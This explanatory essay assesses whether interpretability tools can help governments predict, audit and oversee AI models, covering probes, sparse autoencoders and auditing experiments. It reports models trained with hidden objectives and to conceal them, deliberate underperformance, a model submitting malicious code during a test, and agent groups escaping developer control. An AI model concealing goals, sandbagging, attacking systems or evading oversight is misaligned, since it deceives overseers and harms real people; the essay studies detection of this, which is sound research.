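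Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its descriptions suggested that the model persistently treated Russian as the user's first language. The researchers traced this to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. This is the kind of explanation the White House wanted, since it gives a developer something to fix.

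The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were connected to what the model did next. Claude was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the descriptions suggested that it was already planning to end on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned the edited text back into numbers and used those to adjust the model's activations. About half the time, the rhyme changed as intended.

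Three of the same researchers later helped to write a more sceptical paper, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). It went back to four published examples, including the Russian replies, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause each time from a description of the behaviour alone. Faulty translations, for instance, are a fairly natural guess for the Russian replies. An engineer with ten plausible guesses still has to find the right one, and the tool may save time there, but the four examples can't show how much.

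Other tools for reading activations are improving too. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in *Circuits Updates* a better way to read the concepts a model represents midway through a computation. Ideally, if a model were asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, such a tool would show "Texas" as an intermediate step before the answer, "Austin". They asked readers to treat the result like preliminary work that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

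### Predicting behaviour

Researchers can already make some useful predictions with probes, simple detectors that Britain's AI Security Institute is also studying. A linear probe is a formula much like the lender's. It takes a model's activations as inputs and raises an alarm if the total is high enough.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison of probes and sparse autoencoders for recognising users who wanted help with something harmful. Many researchers then saw sparse autoencoders as the field's most promising method. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a short list of active "features", each ideally standing for one concept. If the features matched the model's real concepts, a detector using only a few of them should ignore accidental patterns and work well on unfamiliar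 prompts.

The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. Some of the new prompts disguised harmful requests in ways not found in the training prompts. Others only looked harmful, for instance because the user wanted a dangerous-sounding sentence repeated in capital letters. The ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on the new prompts. Detectors that used a single feature could not fit the training examples, and those with about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

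The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had put too much effort into them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simpler methods could match them on several tasks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they recovered only 9% of the true features in a test on artificial data, where researchers knew what those features were.

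The autoencoders did help the Google team in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets, which the probes might otherwise have learned to rely on. Still, the result was a bigger setback for sparse autoencoders than for governments. A ministry that wants a cheap alarm for misuse can use a probe, although the probe won't explain why it raised the alarm.

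Probes can also help people decide when to rely on a model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes work from 2025 that used a model's internal activity to predict its errors on unfamiliar kinds of data. A hospital could use these predictions to pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

It is harder to predict how a model will behave when its circumstances change. The intelligence unit whose model may rely on the enemy's transmitter faces this problem. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools help with such questions.

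In one case, the researchers asked Google's Gemma model to explain a short piece of computer code that picks a random number. The code had two settings with misleading names, "max" and "min". With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it produced numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the settings "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

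The researchers collected many such cases from real conversations and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Sometimes Opus saw only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when the researchers replaced Opus with other AI systems, and when they had another Claude model spend a night improving the instructions for the tools.

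The descriptions from the natural language autoencoder usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour. But for changes that affected behaviour, they stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases, so Opus had to guess at it, much as an analyst would.

This is probably the best evidence so far on DARPA's hope that operators will "accurately predict, explain, and audit" models, and it is discouraging. An important limit is that the tools could only read the activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. The test therefore doesn't cover the experiment that swapped Texas for California. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly describes detecting failures in unfamiliar conditions as a significant challenge for current methods in the wider field.

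### Auditing a model

Researchers usually test auditing methods by planting a fault in a model and asking someone else to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed the system scoring its answers would reward. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

Those three teams could study the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth, which failed, had only the access a customer gets. The experiment therefore can't show how much interpretability helped apart from the training data. A government department that buys a commercial model would normally have the same access as the fourth team. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to AI investigators in 2026, those with the natural language autoencoder found the root cause more often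 than those with other tools, and could succeed without the training data.

A larger experiment, *AuditBench*, gave a less encouraging result. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making 896 investigations per set. In each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

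| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many attempts to make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many answers whose opening words the investigator had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods don't look inside the model, although the supplier must let the investigator bypass the usual chat format. Tools that read or change the activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the models trained hardest not to confess, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools, partly because it wasted time on false leads.

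In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. It discovered this scepticism in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with the best methods that did not examine the model's internals. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a more capable investigator might use the internal tools better.

Planted faults may also be too easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves traces that have nothing to do with the conversation. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, that word may be active inside the model even when the user asks about the weather. Natural faults usually come from something in the conversation, so an investigator has no unrelated word to notice.

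Looking inside a model may matter most when the model underperforms on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Taylor and others in which outside access was not enough to identify such models, a problem that also worries Britain's AI Security Institute.

Real incidents have given investigators more urgent work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to find the root causes of its models' misbehaviour, including attacks on real people and systems. In one such incident, in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a British test. The AI Security Institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that this didn't make attacks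 less frequent. The institute could therefore rule out the explanation that the model simply believed the target wasn't real, without needing access to the model's internals.

Lindsey argues that such inquiries often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. It is reasonable to hope that interpretability can reveal this, but investigators of a real incident don't know the correct explanation in advance, as researchers do when they plant a fault themselves. Investigators can only judge an internal explanation by whether it agrees with other evidence, which is how Anthropic checked its explanation of the Russian replies.

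### Where lives are at stake

A limit of ordinary testing explains much of the interest in looking inside models. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

3 ÷ 3,000,000 = 1 in a million

It would take about three million tests without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, and the result would hold only if those uses resembled the tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly argues that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. It supports mechanistic methods partly because, in situations like this, people need assurance about conditions they haven't tested.

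To assure a commander that a model has no hidden trigger, researchers would need to know that they had missed nothing, and they are a long way from that. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has written that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

DARPA seems to accept that interpretability alone can't justify using a system, since its guide treats it as one part of a broader case, together with monitoring and containment. Tests with radiologists in DARPA's earlier programme had already shown that explanations aren't enough.

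Interpretability may bring easier gains in decisions where the law requires an explanation and no lives are at stake. Amodei argues that opacity keeps AI out of such decisions. A lender needs to explain accurately why it refused a particular applicant, which is much less demanding than proving that the system will never fail.

### The sceptics and their critics

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a general case against mechanistic interpretability. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, so an explanation of that length would be about a billion times shorter than the model. It would inevitably leave out rare cases, which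 are often the dangerous ones.

They also think interpretability has a poor track record. A popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a neural network gave almost the same results after researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, and their explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly.

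The argument about length is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model. An investigator who wants to know why a model replied in Russian needs an explanation of only that reply, which may well fit in a paragraph. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer, because explaining outputs one at a time reveals little about outputs nobody has seen yet.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would still look inside models, but they prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, and to strengthen or weaken those patterns to change behaviour. Much of the recent evidence supports them. Google's probes work in a similar way, and Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, noted that pushing a model's activations in one direction had worked better than complex methods when Anthropic studied whether Claude knew it was being tested.

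In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, says he used to believe that people must look inside an AI to detect deception, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but should find it much harder to fake its own thoughts. He now thinks this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than other methods, since its tools contain errors too. He doesn't expect any current approach to make superintelligence safe with high reliability, which he loosely defines as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

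He still wants the research, as one check among several. Suppose that reading a model's written reasoning misses 20% of deceptive models, and that a probe on its activations also misses 20%. If the two methods fail independently, together they miss only 4%.

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

It would take five independent checks of that quality to reach 99.9%. A second check adds nothing if it misses the same models as the first, so a probe is most valuable when it makes different mistakes from the other checks, even if it isn't very accurate.

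The need for a second check is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites a similar trend at OpenAI. People who rely on reading a model's reasoning will therefore see less of it.

In a comment on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince others that the model was deceptive. A minister can show the public a transcript in which a model lies, but would find a high probe score much harder to defend against a company that disagreed.

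Christopher Potts of Stanford University replied to the sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the number of success stories was rising fast. But he called a 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Cammarata argued that neural networks may be much easier to understand than people had thought. His example was a neuron that seemed to have two unrelated functions because it responded to both cars and cats. Cammarata says it was detecting a V shape that both have in common.

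Two leading company teams have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that should help within 6 to 18 months. Companies are now less interested in the more ambitious work, which strengthens the case for funding it publicly, though AI Forge's 12-month projects may be too short for it.

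### Whether it speeds up capabilities

Some people who worry about AI fear that researchers who understand models better will also help companies build more powerful ones, and there are good reasons to take this seriously. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that developers could identify the internal activity that helps a model cope with unfamiliar data, then reward it during training. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about the length of explanations also supports this concern, since a model with a short explanation could probably be replaced by a much smaller and cheaper one. In both cases, the danger would be greatest if the research succeeded.

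A developer could show that interpretability improves models by training two with the same data and computing power and using interpretability findings in only one. A company's account of how such research led to a better design would also be evidence. The evidence so far is weaker than either of these. The 2026 review offers a proposal but no model that anyone has improved this way. Finding faulty training data, as Anthropic did, improves the product, but so does any other quality check.

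Commercial interest is also ambiguous evidence. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI might want better models, better oversight, or both. Groups of AI agents had escaped their developers' control that summer, which gave every large company a reason to want oversight.

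The White House is unlikely to see faster progress as a drawback, because its plan aims to extend America's lead in AI. Faster progress is more of a worry for people who support interpretability in the hope of gaining time. They would be worse off if the research sped up the arrival of dangerous models more than it improved people's ability to check them, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare the two.

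### Whether research replaces stronger measures

Governments might also fund research to avoid doing anything harder. It would be good evidence of this if an official cited a research programme as a reason to reject a safety rule, or if a legislator dropped a bill once the research received funding. Neither Trump nor Newsom cited such research when he rejected limits on AI.

DARPA's guide does include one decision that came before the research. One of its robustness challenges concerns AI systems that keep learning while in use, which an enemy could slowly corrupt with false data. DARPA says the military benefits of such systems "outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to solve the security problems. The researchers may find good defences, but the decision to go ahead does not depend on their findings.

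A false sense of security could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Another reader of Nanda's post feared that people would become overconfident that their methods catch everything, and make decisions based on that. DARPA has the same worry about fluent but unfaithful explanations. A hospital might keep a doctor in charge of an opaque system, but remove the doctor once the system came with convincing explanations.

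Researchers' attention is also limited. In another comment on the post, someone complained that people in AI safety had focused too heavily on tractable work such as interpretability and testing, while broader problems got less attention. This is one person's impression, and it concerns researchers' choices rather than government policy.

Nanda sees three options for superintelligence: to not create it, to rely on less powerful AI systems to find better safety methods, or to deploy it without reliable safeguards and "roll the dice". He doesn't offer his field, interpretability, as an alternative to limits, so governments that expect it to make the first option unnecessary are more confident in the research than he is.
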